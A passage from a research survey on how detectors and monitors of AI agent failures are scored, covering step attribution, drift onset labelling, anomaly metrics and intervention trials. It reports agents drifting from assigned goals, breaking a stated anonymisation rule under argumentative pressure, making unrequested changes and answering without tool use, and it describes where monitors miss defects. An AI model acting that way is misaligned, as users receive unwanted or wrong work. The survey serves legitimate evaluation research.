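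The 530 sessions outside the 11.1% may still contain identifiable mistakes. Under Zhang and colleagues' Who&When definition, a step is a decisive error if correcting it and continuing correctly would have led to success. Giving up can meet this definition, since the agent might have succeeded by taking the right action instead of transferring. Re-execution only identifies steps that ruled out success, and a session can easily contain a decisive error without containing such a step.

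The share of failures with an irreversible step also depends heavily on the setting. For GPT-4.1 on τ²-bench, 87.4% of 199 telecom failures had such a step, compared with 63.3% of 60 retail failures. Naagarajan and Streif checked whether their method reproduced the benchmark's own verdicts on complete sessions. It did so for all 100 telecom sessions but only 80 of 100 airline sessions, so they left out the airline tasks.

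They also tested 198 failed coding sessions by applying the reference repair after each step and rerunning the tests. Only 7.6% reached a point where the repair no longer worked. When they checked whether the repair could still be applied to the files, without running the tests, the figure rose to 52.4%. The result depends so much on what counts as recoverable that anyone reporting such a share needs to say which check they used.

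### One label or several

Even where mistakes are easy to identify, choosing a single one can be arbitrary. Naagarajan and Streif found that 81.1% of 143 TRAIL sessions contain more than one annotated error span, with an average of four. They argue that a single labelled step is often ill-posed, and cite two newer benchmarks in support: Who&When Pro, and the multi-perspective benchmark in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* by In, Tanjim and colleagues (2026).

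A session may contain errors besides the one Who&When Pro plants, and another step may be a better place to intervene. Suppose an agent chooses a poor source at step 2, misreads it at step 5 and skips a final check at step 9. Correcting any of the three might have saved the session, but exact matching against one label would count two useful answers as wrong. A single label fits even less well when misbehaviour builds up over many steps.

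A single step still gives an engineer a place to start reading. It also suits an irreversible action, such as cancelling the wrong booking, because a detector that flags the error only after that step has missed the last chance to prevent the damage. For other failures, it would be fairer to accept any of several justified steps and to report the number of errors found alongside the precision of the answers. The baseline would then have to be scored against the same accepted steps, since accepting more answers also helps a detector that guesses.

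Errors in individual sessions may matter less when an engineer wants to know which part of a system to improve. In the hand-designed Who&When sessions, the agent that the annotators named most often was also the one named most often by each of Zhang and colleagues' three methods. But naming the right agent may not require much understanding. A crude rule by Naagarajan and Streif, which looks for error messages, repetition and changes of topic, named the right agent in 65.5% of these sessions, compared with 50.0% for their GPT-4o judge. These scores should be compared with a baseline that always names the agent most often at fault, since that baseline would score well if one agent caused most of the failures.

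### Collections without good sessions

Who&When contains only failed sessions, so it can't measure false alarms on successful ones. A detector that always names a step could score well on it and still be useless for finding failures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sessions fail and the detector names a step in all 1,000. At RAFFLES's 51.6% accuracy, it would name the right step in about 26 of the failed sessions and the wrong step in about 24, and it would raise false alarms on all 950 successful sessions.

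One detector could first select the sessions that probably failed. In the previous section's projection, 127 flagged sessions included 32 failures. If a second detector then named the right step in 51.6% of these failures, an engineer would get the right step for about 16 of the 127 sessions. This assumes that the accuracy on Who&When carries over to other sessions and that the first detector doesn't mainly select failures that are easier or harder to explain.

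TRAIL can measure false alarms on individual spans, since most of its spans have no labelled error. But annotators found at least one error in 144 of its 148 sessions, which leaves only four clean sessions. Even if a detector flagged none of those four, its actual false-positive rate per session could be above 50%.

ProcessBench, a collection of step-by-step solutions to math problems, includes correct solutions and lets the detector answer that there is no error. An agent collection could do the same, but it couldn't assume that successful sessions are free of errors. TRAIL includes both successful and failed sessions, and nearly all of them contain errors. Annotators would have to read the successful sessions as closely as the failed ones.

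## Drift, which has no clear starting step

An agent can leave its task in small steps that each follow sensibly from the one before. Dubey's detector caught most of the planted drift in four of five collections, but that drift was an abrupt change of goal at a known step. When drift develops by itself, people have to decide where it began, and they can reasonably disagree.

### Two onsets, ten steps apart

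In this invented session, the user asks a coding agent to add customers' phone numbers to a spreadsheet export.

| Steps | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1–7 | adds the phone column, runs the tests and notices three different phone formats in the output |
| 8 | writes a function that converts phone numbers to one format |
| 9–12 | uses the function in the export and tests it |
| 13–17 | moves the function into a module that the whole program shares |
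| 18 | changes the sign-up form so that it uses the function |
| 19–24 | rewrites the phone numbers in the customer database |

One annotator puts the onset at step 8, because the user asked for phone numbers, not for a new format. Another puts it at step 18, because a readable export plausibly needs a single format and steps 13 to 17 only tidy up code that the export uses, but the sign-up form has nothing to do with the export. Both annotators read the session carefully and agree that it drifted, but an alarm at step 10 is two steps late by the first label, while by the second it is eight steps early and counts as a false alarm.

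Rereading the log wouldn't settle this, because it doesn't contain everything the user wanted. If the spreadsheet goes to a program that accepts only one phone format, step 8 was necessary. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that users rarely list which actions are off-limits, so the agent has to infer them. A scorer could list them in the instruction, but according to the paper, the agent would then only have to match its actions against the text, which is a different task.

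A change of plan can also be legitimate. If the tests at step 7 had shown that the database had no phone field, the agent would have had to change the database to do what the user asked. A detector that compares each step with the wording of the request might wrongly flag this change.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of how much depends on the user. A developer asked why slide 2 of a presentation was in landscape format, and the agent changed the shape of the slides. Many people who ask such a question want a fix, but this developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape and said so only in the next message.

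### What Meta's classifiers counted

Nanda and colleagues define specification drift as any deviation from the user's original requirements, so it doesn't have to be gradual. In their main example, a user tells the agent to run a particular code-review tool and the agent reads the code by hand instead, a mistake with a fairly clear starting step. Their two types of drift, not following instructions and making unrequested changes, also overlap. The definition of the first includes excessive editing, which could equally count as the second.

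The team first read hundreds of sessions that users had marked "Dislike" and sorted the problems into categories. They built a language-model classifier for each category, with real user complaints as examples in the prompt. Each classifier takes the conversation up to a given step and outputs yes or no. Over five weeks, the classifiers flagged 15.95% of sessions for not following instructions and 6.62% for unrequested changes. One session can have both problems, so the share flagged for drift of either type is between 16% and 23%.

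Nanda and colleagues required a precision of at least 80%, but they don't report each classifier's precision or any classifier's recall. The 85.71% precision in the paper is for a different judge, which decides whether an agent recovered after a warning. Without recall, readers can't work out the share of sessions that drifted from the share that a classifier flagged. As in the comparison of Advani's detector with the judge, precision times the flagged share equals recall times the true share. At a precision of 80%, the flagged share of 15.95% would correspond to a true share of 12.8% if recall were 100%, and 25.5% if recall were 50%.

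The precision may also be lower in production than in the sample on which the team measured it. The paper doesn't report how common drift was in that sample. If half of the sessions had drifted, a precision of 80% would mean that recall was four times the false-positive rate, so a recall of 49% would imply a false-positive rate of about 12%. If only 10% of production sessions had drifted, a classifier with those rates would flag about 16% of all sessions, and about 31% of its flags would be right.

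Comparisons between models may be more reliable than the rates themselves. The classifier flagged 18.69% of sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for not following instructions, and 13.19% with Claude Opus 4.5. If it makes the same kinds of mistakes on both, the difference is probably real, although users may have given the two models different tasks. None of these labels marks the step where drift started, so they can't be used to measure how quickly the paper's system detects it.

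### Degrees of drift and users' complaints

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Meta, replaces the yes/no verdict with a five-level scale, from perfect alignment to major drift. Its system infers the developer's intent from the conversation and related documents, writes a separate description of the finished code change, and compares the two to pick a level. Unrequested changes count against the agent only if they are risky or clearly out of scope, so an agent that adds a missing check for empty values is not marked down. The function at step 8 of the invented session would probably be acceptable under this rule.

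The team also had people score 118 code changes on the same scale, with 18 to 31 changes at each level.

| Level chosen by people | Code changes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect alignment | 24 | 95% | 83% |
| Minor drift | 18 | 58% | 78% |
| Moderate drift | 20 | 33% | 35% |
| Significant drift | 25 | 47% | 36% |
| Major drift | 31 | 79% | 84% |

The system performed worst in the middle of the scale, although most of its errors were only one level off. The human labels may also be less certain there, but Maddila and colleagues don't report how often two people chose the same level.

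The first row also contains the results of a yes/no test for any drift. The system rated 21 changes as perfectly aligned, and 20 of them were, so it missed one of the 94 drifting changes and wrongly flagged 4 of the 24 aligned ones. If only 10% of changes drifted, its precision would be about 40%. With just 24 aligned changes, the interval for the false-positive rate runs from 7% to 36%, so precision could be anywhere from about 23% to 62%. The labels also cover only the finished change, so they don't show when drift began and leave out any drift that the agent reversed before finishing.

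Tang and colleagues count only problems that the user objected to, so they don't have to judge what the user wanted. GPT-5.4 found 29,896 candidate episodes in 20,574 public coding sessions, and a second pass by the same model rejected 46% of them. In 39% of the rejected episodes, the first pass had flagged something the user never complained about. In another 36%, it had flagged the agent for not doing something that the agent might have done outside the log. Two experts accepted 93% of a sample of 200 of the remaining episodes.

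These episodes are a fairly reliable record of complaints, but users don't complain about all drift. If a developer quietly undoes an unwanted edit, the session gets no label, and a detector that correctly flags it appears to have raised a false alarm. The complaint also comes after the drift, possibly many steps later, so its position shows only the latest step at which the drift could have started.

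### Simulations with a known goal

A simulation can fix the goal in advance and make it possible to measure whether each action is right or wrong. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that manages a portfolio of shares. Its goal is to minimise carbon emissions in some runs and to maximise profit in others, and a different group of shares serves each goal. Emails and news articles then push the agent towards the other goal, but never instruct it to switch.

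Let $\phi$ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in the right group over a run. The drift score compares a run under pressure with a baseline run:

$$\text{drift} = \max(0,\; \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{pressure}})$$

If the agent invests 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. The subtraction separates drift from poor ability, since an agent that picks the wrong shares even without pressure hasn't drifted. When the goal was profit and the prompt only stated that goal, the four models, all from 2024, scored between 0.51 and 0.93.

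Because this score covers the whole run, it falls only slowly after an agent recovers. Suppose an agent has the same budget in each of 30 quarters and invests wrongly only in quarters 11 to 15. Its final score is 5/30, or 0.17, even though it spent the second half of the run on task. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, score the agent's current investments instead:

$$\text{drift}_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{right}_t - \text{wrong}_t}{\text{total}_t}$$

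This score is 0 when all the money is in the right shares and 1 when it is all in the wrong ones, so it returns to 0 after a full recovery. It can also be used to define when drift starts, for example as the first quarter with a score above 0.2. That threshold is arbitrary, but two scorers who use it will always pick the same quarter.

Unclear instructions can lead to behaviour that looks like drift, even when the goal is explicit. Menon and colleagues noticed that agents often described the right goal but still had drift scores above zero. They suspected that the prompt was ambiguous, so they added an instruction that the agent must use its entire budget, including shares it already held. GPT-5-mini then began to follow the goal consistently, while most other models changed little.

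Nearly all the newer models tested resisted 30 steps of pressure. But when these models took over a session in which the older GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. The new agent's first action may already be off task, so a scorer has to decide whether drift began at the step where the old agent left the goal or the step where the new one failed to return to it.

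*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for coding. The agent receives 12 requests and one rule, such as always anonymising user records, while comments in the code contain arguments against the rule. After each request, a simple text search checks the new code for violations. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini had broken the rule by the ninth request in all ten runs.

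The team found the text search more reliable than a judge, Gemini 3 Flash, that looked for deliberate violations. In some runs without pressure, the search found a rising number of violations while the judge found no deliberate ones. The agent may just have failed to apply the rule. Whether this counts as drift depends on whether the definition requires intent, but the user gets unwanted code either way.

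All three of these papers measure agents, not detectors. Their step-by-step scores could serve as labels for a detector, but matching those labels would be little evidence that it could handle the phone-number session, where the user never wrote down a rule. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gets closer to ordinary drift. It pairs each drifting session with a healthy reference session and treats the step where the two first diverge as the onset. The collection also includes failures without such a reference, for example when the agent leaves part of the task unfinished or keeps going after completing it. A recorded production session normally has no healthy counterpart either.

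### Steps, episodes and duplicate alarms

Drift usually affects a stretch of steps, so the scorer also has to decide how much of the stretch a detector must flag. Suppose a collection contains one unbroken stretch of 90 drifting steps and nine of 10 steps each. A detector that flags all of the long stretch and none of the short ones has a recall of 50% by step and 10% by stretch.

*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), a study of assistants for older adults, counts drift both ways. It treats these results as exploratory because its drift labels were less reliable than its other measures. Counting episodes also requires a rule for gaps. If the agent in the phone-number session briefly returns to the export at step 12 and then resumes the unrequested work, the drift could count as one episode or two.

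Counting duplicate alarms separately can make precision look much higher than it is for a reviewer. Suppose a detector raises 30 alarms during one stretch of drift and 10 isolated false alarms elsewhere. If each alarm counts separately, precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%. If the 30 alarms count as one because they all lead the reviewer to the same problem, precision is 1 out of 11, or 9%.

The same difficulty affects a test by Nanda and colleagues in which their system checked each session every five steps. It flagged about 719 (18.61%) of the 3,864 checks across 711 sessions. Those flags could be spread over nearly all the sessions or concentrated in a small share, so we can't tell from the 18.61% how many sessions contained misbehaviour.

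### Crediting a whole stretch for one alarm

Researchers who look for unusual stretches in data such as sensor readings have worked on these scoring problems for longer. For years their standard method was point adjustment, which counts every step in an unusual stretch as correctly flagged if the detector flags any one of them. The reasoning, according to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), is that a single alarm is enough for a human operator to look at the data and find the rest.

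This reasoning is sensible for agent sessions too, but the resulting scores can be very misleading. Take a session of 1,000 steps with a drifting stretch of 100, and a detector that fires at random on 2% of steps. On average it raises 20 alarms, 2 inside the stretch and 18 outside. The chance that at least one alarm falls inside the stretch is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

With point adjustment, the detector therefore gets credit for about 87 of the 100 drifting steps on average. It still has 18 false alarms, so its precision is 87/(87 + 18), or 83%.

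| How the scorer counts | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step separately | 2% | 10% | 0.03 |
| Point adjustment | 87% | 83% | 0.85 |
| Recall by stretch, precision by step | 87% | 10% | 0.18 |

These figures pool many such sessions. In a single session, the adjusted F1 is about 0.92 if the detector happens to flag a step in the stretch, and zero if it doesn't.

Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores can reach a nearly perfect F1 under point adjustment, as Lyu (2026) recounts in *Did We Actually Fix It?*. Point adjustment also greatly raises the scores of real detectors. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 with the same alarms.

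Point adjustment inflates scores most on long stretches, so it is particularly unsuitable for drift. The random detector has a 6% chance of flagging at least one step of a three-step loop, compared with 87% for the 100-step drift. Point-adjusted scores would therefore make the detector look good at finding drift and bad at finding loops, even though it flags steps at random in both cases.

The last row of the table keeps the sensible part of the idea, that one alarm is enough to find the stretch, but counts that alarm only once as correct in the precision calculation. *Navigating the Metric Maze* recommends this combination, called the composite F-score, for cases where a warning at any time during the anomaly is enough. The 87% recall is still mostly luck, so it needs to appear next to the recall of a random detector that fires equally often.

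Another correction, PA%K, credits the whole stretch only if the detector flags at least K% of it, as *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) explains. With K at 5%, the random detector would get credit for the stretch only about 5% of the time. But a detector that raises only one well-timed alarm during a 100-step drift would also get no credit, even if that alarm was all the user needed.

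In a single-author preprint, Lyu tested replacements for point adjustment on six collections of time series. In one attempt, a detector that gave random scores reached 90% of the best real detector's result on at most 2% of series under PA%K, and on at most 11% under affiliation-F1, which gives credit according to the distance between alarms and anomalies. When Lyu kept the best of three random attempts, the share rose to more than a quarter under affiliation-F1 but hardly changed under PA%K on most collections. Someone who tries several detectors and reports only the best result on the test set gets some of the same benefit from luck.

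### Partial credit and tolerance around the onset

*Precision and Recall for Time Series* (2018) redefines both measures for stretches instead of single points. For each true stretch, the recall formula combines credit for finding it at all with credit for how much of it the detector flagged. In slightly simplified notation,

$$\text{recall} = \alpha E + (1-\alpha)\,\gamma\,\omega$$

$E$ is 1 if any alarm overlaps the stretch and 0 otherwise. The overlap $\omega$ is the share of the stretch that the detector flagged, and it can give more weight to early steps. If the stretch contains $k$ separate runs of flagged steps, the scorer can set $\gamma$ to $1/k$, which penalises duplicate alarms. The scorer also chooses $\alpha$ and averages the results over all true stretches.

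Suppose a detector flags 20 of the 100 drifting steps, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and all steps have equal weight. If the 20 steps are consecutive, recall is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. If they form four separate runs, the second term is divided by four and recall is 0.525. The random detector would average about 0.44, nearly all from $E$. With $\alpha$ at 0, its average would be about 0.01. Two papers can therefore report very different range-based recall for the same alarms, so readers need to know $\alpha$ to compare them.

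Range-based precision isn't necessarily higher for an early alarm than for a late one. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives the example of a four-step anomaly, where a single alarm has a precision of 1 whether it comes on the first step or the last. Someone who wants to stop a drifting agent therefore needs the delay before the alarm as a separate figure.

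A scorer can require early detection by counting only alarms within a set number of steps after the onset. But this rule depends on the onset label, which is the one annotators find hardest to agree on. In the phone-number session, one annotator put the onset at step 8 and the other at step 18. With a limit of ten steps, alarms at steps 8 to 17 count under the first label and only later alarms count under the second, so no alarm counts under both.

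A tolerance window on both sides of the onset allows for this disagreement but, like the near matches on Who&When, also rewards guessing. With $w$ steps in each direction, the random detector hits the window with probability $1 - 0.98^{2w+1}$. That is 2% for the exact step, 35% for a window of ten steps each way and 64% for 25 steps. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) corrects a similar problem by subtracting the expected score of a random detector and rescaling:

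$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{random score}}$$

Suppose a real detector that also fires on 2% of steps catches 60% of onsets within ten steps and 70% within 25. The wider window catches more onsets, but the adjusted score falls from 0.39 to 0.16.

It may be better to keep both annotators' onsets than to widen a window around one of them. In the phone-number session, the scorer would count alarms before step 8 as false and alarms from step 18 onwards as correct, and would report alarms from step 8 to step 17 separately as disputed. An alarm at step 20 would have a delay of 2 to 12 steps.

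## What would have happened if the alarm had been acted on

An early alarm is useful only if acting on it improves the result. A recording can't show this, because it contains only what the agent did when nobody interrupted it. In the invented session with the failing test in `dates.py`, a loop detector could raise an alarm at step 6. Stopping the agent there would have saved seven steps and prevented two unrequested edits, but it would also have prevented the fix that made the test pass at step 13.

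### Steps saved in replay

In their replay of the SWE-agent sessions, Cho and colleagues also calculated how much of each session remained after the monitor's first alarm. On average, the alarm came 32% of the way through, and the paper reports 16,711 steps saved. If the monitor had stopped every session it flagged, including 53 of the 63 successful ones, the agent would have solved only 10 of the 400 tasks.

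The results table doesn't show whether the 16,711 steps include those 53 successes, but the figures for SWE-smith, the synthetic coding tasks, suggest they don't. The monitor flagged all 100 SWE-smith test sessions, on average 17% of the way through. Those sessions contain 5,500 steps, so stopping all of them when flagged should save roughly 4,500, but the paper reports 936. Only 16 of the sessions failed, and failed SWE-smith sessions average about 67 steps. Saving 83% of the steps in 16 such sessions gives 890, close to the reported figure. The total therefore appears to count only sessions that failed, although a live monitor would have to stop sessions before their outcomes were known.

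Leaving out the wrongly stopped sessions makes the monitor look more efficient than it is. The SWE-agent test sessions contain 22,288 steps, or 354 for each of the 63 solved tasks. Stopping the failed sessions would save 16,711 steps, but the monitor would also stop 53 of the successful ones. That leaves 5,577 steps for 10 solved tasks, or 558 each. Stopping the 53 successes would save some steps too, but successful sessions are short. Even if those 53 had used no steps, each solved task would still take about 380.

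A correctly stopped session also leaves a task that somebody still has to finish. The average SWE-agent session takes 56 steps, so restarting all 375 flagged sessions once would take about 20,900 steps, more than stopping them would have saved. Some of the restarts would succeed, but we can't tell how many from the recordings.

"Steps saved" is therefore an upper estimate. It is most accurate when the monitor flags no successes and nobody intends to retry the task. The strictest cycle-rate threshold meets the first condition in these recordings, since all 38 sessions it flagged had failed. Its alarms came 59% of the way through a session on average, so there were fewer steps left to save.

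### A control arm for withheld answers

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tests a monitor that withholds an agent's answer when the session looks suspicious. One layer withholds the answer after the second tool error or malformed call. Another does so if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. A third only logs expressions of uncertainty.

Withholding answers reduces the number of wrong ones even if the monitor picks which to withhold at random. Gurram therefore ran the same tasks without the monitor as a control. An abstention counts as correct if the control run's answer to that task was wrong, so abstaining at random would have an average precision equal to the control's error rate.

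These results are all from the same run with GPT-4o-mini:

| Layer | Tasks | Labels | Abstentions | Precision | Control's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | 600 | text match | 139 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Unsupported numbers | 600 | text match | 62 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Both | 600 | text match | 201 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Both | 475 | validator | 186 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

According to the text-match labels, the monitor reduced the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%. Random abstention at the same rate would have reduced it to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from choosing the right answers to withhold. The layer for unsupported numbers did worse than random abstention, partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures.

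With the validator's labels, even the 4-point difference disappears. The control was wrong on 100 of the 186 tasks where the monitor abstained, while abstaining on the same number of tasks at random would have caught about 130 errors. The monitor arm gave 103 fewer correct answers than the control (41 against 144) but only 83 fewer wrong ones.

The validator's labels are more credible than the text match's. The text match accepts an answer if it shares certain words with a stored reference, but the references describe the task, for example "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and don't contain the right answer. On 100 hand-labelled sessions, its agreement with the human labels was no better than chance. The validator determines which tool calls the request needed, recomputes their results and checks the agent's calls and answer against them. However, Gurram developed its rules while looking at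 some of the same data, and it can't score every task.

A control answer may differ from the one that the monitor withheld, since two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini differed on about 15% of labels. Gurram attributes part of the poor result to this variation, but random variation would pull the count towards 130, not below it. A more likely explanation is that the agent often answered without running any tool. The validator always counts such answers as wrong, but they produce no tool errors for the monitor to detect. The monitor therefore mostly withheld answers from sessions in which the agent had at least tried to use its tools.

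Many of the tool errors were also avoidable, because the program running the agent didn't tell it which parameters each tool accepted. When Gurram added this information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy without the monitor rose from 28.2% to 54.5%, and the tool-error layer fired on only 2.7% of sessions. In earlier versions of the preprint, Gurram claimed that the monitor reduced hallucination in every model that called tools, but has since withdrawn the claim because the reduction reflected how often the monitor abstained.

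### Rolling back and trying again

Dubey tried to repair flagged sessions. The flags came from the fixed checks that recompute totals and look for missing calls, not from the surprise-based detector. The checks flagged 55 of 120 sessions, and all 55 were real failures. Dubey restored each one to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let the agent continue from there with fresh model calls. A separate program, whose answers the agent never saw, graded the new result.

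A second try can succeed by luck, so a repair method has to fix more failures than retrying alone does. Suppose an agent solves each of 50 easy tasks 90% of the time and each of 50 hard tasks 10% of the time. On average it fails 5 easy tasks and 45 hard ones. If it retries those 50 failed tasks without any diagnosis or advice, it solves an average of 4.5 easy ones and 4.5 hard ones, or 18% of the failures.

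Dubey measured it with a resampling control, which rolls the session back to the same point and adds nothing to the prompt. The other methods each add different information. Each percentage is the average of three attempts on all 55 sessions.

| Added after rollback | Recovered | p-value against resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 16% | – |
| Which check failed, without values | 45% | 0.0005 |
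| General instruction to check again | 36% | 0.035 |
| What the check found, with values | 36% | 0.019 |
| Instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 0.17 |
| An adaptive policy | 21% | 0.61 |

Testing five methods makes it more likely that at least one will look good by chance, so Dubey requires a p-value below 0.05/5, or 0.01. Of the five methods, only naming the failed check meets that threshold. It is surprising that supplying the values didn't help more, because 26 of the 55 messages with values contained the correct total.

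Naming the failed check raised task success from 52% to 73%, which fits an increase from 63 to 88 of the 120 sessions. Resampling alone would have recovered about 9 of the 55 failures and brought success to 60%. So 7 or 8 of the 21 points came from the second try, and the other 13 from the message.

This gain also depends on the checks not flagging correct sessions. They flagged none of the 63 successful sessions here and none of 64 in a later collection, whereas the surprise detector flagged 11 of the 63. Rolling back those 11 would have given the agent a chance to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

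In a small live test with five runs for each of five types of planted fault, every behavioural alarm led to a repair attempt, but retrying fixed only goal drift, in four of five runs. When the tool itself was broken, the agent got the same bad result again. Stopping helped in the looping runs, which ended after 10 steps instead of 30. The system actually stopped these runs, whereas the steps saved in replay come from sessions that it did not stop.

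### When a good detector makes the agent worse

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak et al., 2026) compares runs of the same tasks with and without interventions. The detector, a small language model trained on task outcomes, had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When the detector predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent retry, or added a warning to the conversation.

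On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, an agent using MiniMax-M2.1 solved 64% of tasks without interventions and between 35% and 39% with them. An agent using GLM-4.7 lost at most 4 points. The detector's AUROC on the MiniMax sessions was about 0.90, so poor detection does not obviously explain such a large loss.

The effect depends on how often interventions rescue failing tasks and how often they spoil successful ones. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those that succeed with it, and $d$ the share of otherwise successful tasks that fail with it. The change in the success rate is

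$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

Intervention raises the success rate only if $p$, the share of tasks that would fail without it, is greater than $d/(r+d)$. Here $r$ is the share of those failing tasks that intervention rescues, and $d$ is the share of otherwise successful tasks that it causes to fail. If $r$ is 20% and $d$ is 10%, intervention helps only when more than a third of tasks would otherwise fail. Stopping a session outright makes $r$ zero, so it can save money but cannot raise the success rate.

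Vasudev and colleagues also tried interrupting an agent at random steps, as often as the detector would have. The agent solved 49% of HotPotQA tasks with random interruptions, 51% with the detector's and 57% with none. Most of the harm therefore came from the interruptions themselves. Nearly all of it came at the first two steps, where the agent often abandoned an answer that was already right. Perfect predictions would have added only 4 to 8 points, while running each task twice and always keeping the better result would have added 7 to 11.

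The paper recommends estimating $p$, $r$ and $d$ on a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching interventions on. In its own pilot, on household tasks in ALFWorld, $p$ was 89%, $r$ was 12% and $d$ was 56%. The break-even failure rate was 82%, so the rule predicted a small benefit.

That pilot was too small for a reliable answer. Its percentages are consistent with 150 runs (50 tasks, three times each), with 16 rescued and 9 spoiled. If interventions made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The estimate of $d$ comes from only 16 successful runs, so its 95% interval is 33% to 77%, even before accounting for runs that share a task.

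In the full test of 202 tasks, the best of four versions raised success from 5.8% to 8.6% (p = 0.014). With Dubey's correction for four comparisons, the p-value would have to be below 0.0125, so this gain is suggestive at most. The losses on HotPotQA with MiniMax are much too large for the same doubt to apply.

### A live trial at Meta

Nanda and colleagues tested their system, Wink, for 15 days on production traffic, which they split in half. In one half, Wink added corrective guidance to the agent's conversation whenever it detected misbehaviour, and in the other half it was off.

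| Measure | Relative change with Wink | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% | 0.0096 |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Engineer interventions per session | −4.2% | 0.014 |
| Agent running time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 |

These effects are averages over all sessions, including the majority in which Wink had nothing to correct, so the effect on sessions that received guidance may be larger. The share of failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. None of the four measures records whether the agent's code was correct.

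The paper's headline figure is much higher. Wink "resolves" 90% of misbehaviours that need a single intervention, according to a language-model judge that read up to 15 steps after the guidance. But the judge saw only sessions that had received guidance, so nobody knows how many agents would have recovered without it. Nanda and colleagues noticed that some recovered before late guidance arrived. Grouping sessions by number of interventions also tends to raise the figure, because a session that goes wrong again is likely to get a second intervention and move to the group with more than one, where the judge found 79% recovered.

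A separate experiment at Meta could supply the missing comparison. The 18.61% flag rate in the previous section came from a random subset of sessions in which the system ran detection but gave no guidance. With guidance, the rate was 15.14%, about a fifth lower. The p-value is extremely low, but the test treats all the checks as independent even though each session contributed five or six. If the same judge assessed recovery in the flagged sessions that received no guidance, the results would show how much of the 90% was due to Wink.

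### What each kind of test supports

| Test | What it compares | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | alarms with the recorded session | the monitor would have fired on these sessions, at these steps, and saved at most this much |
| Re-execution with a control | the same tasks with and without the intervention | the intervention helped this agent on these tasks and with these tools |
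| Randomised live trial | real sessions assigned by chance to have the system on or off | the whole system improved the chosen measures for these users |

Re-running a session requires restoring its environment, which is easy with simulated tools but often impossible once an agent has sent an email or changed a shared database. The control also has to match the claim. A resampling control tests whether a repair message does more than a second try, a random-abstention control tests whether a monitor chooses the right answers to withhold, and a no-intervention control tests whether intervening is worthwhile.

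A live trial doesn't require restoring anything, but it needs many more sessions if the effect is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in task success at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 80 sessions in each group if the rise is from 52% to 73%, and about 9,800 if it is from 50% to 52%.

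## A model judge checked against complete human reading

Interventions can't help with misbehaviour that never triggers an alarm, so someone also has to read the unflagged sessions to find out how much a detector misses. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report such a reading in *Catching One in Five*, for a food-ordering agent run by their company, Lumivate. The agent's automatic pass/fail gate flagged none of 100 sessions, but human review found 23 defects in them.

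### The agent, the judge and the gate

The agent takes orders by conversation for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. It searches the menu, changes the customer's cart, answers product questions and applies dietary restrictions. It should place an order only after the customer explicitly confirms it. The study covers one brand, which sells coffee in Singapore to customers who write in English, Mandarin or a mix of the two.

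A program generates each conversation without real customers. It picks a language, a length of five to nine customer messages, and a scenario, such as a large group order or a cancellation. Each conversation is one session, which the paper calls a round.

Two mechanisms then assess the session. A language-model judge gives it a pass or fail on each of three criteria: whether the agent met the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice, and personalised the conversation. The judge can also add a note about a suspected bug. Any fail from the judge goes into a ledger of cases for later testing.

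The gate is ordinary code that fails a session only if the agent crashes, returns no response or violates a fixed assertion. Zhang and colleagues checked the code and confirmed that the judge's scores and notes have no effect on the gate.

To establish the ground truth, an analyst read every message and tool call, and recorded a "pattern" only if the same misbehaviour recurred across sessions, scenarios or languages.

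### Two recall figures in different units

| Batch | Sessions | Found by human review | Caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R166–R196 | 31 | 9 patterns | 2 | 22% | 6% to 55% |
| R166–R265 | 100 | 23 defects | 0 | 0% | 0% to 14% |

The rows can't be combined into a single recall of 2 out of 32, or 6%, because a pattern can include many defects and the system gets credit for the whole pattern if it catches the problem at all. For example, if one pattern occurs 18 times and another twice, a detector that catches one occurrence of the first and both of the second has a recall of 100% by pattern and 15% by occurrence.

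The session numbers in the first row, 31 in all, also appear among the second row's 100, on which the gate flagged nothing. If the numbers refer to the same runs, the gate can't have caught the two patterns that the paper credits it with in the first row. Those patterns most likely came from the ledger, which records the judge's low scores. In that case, the first row measures the judge, not the gate.

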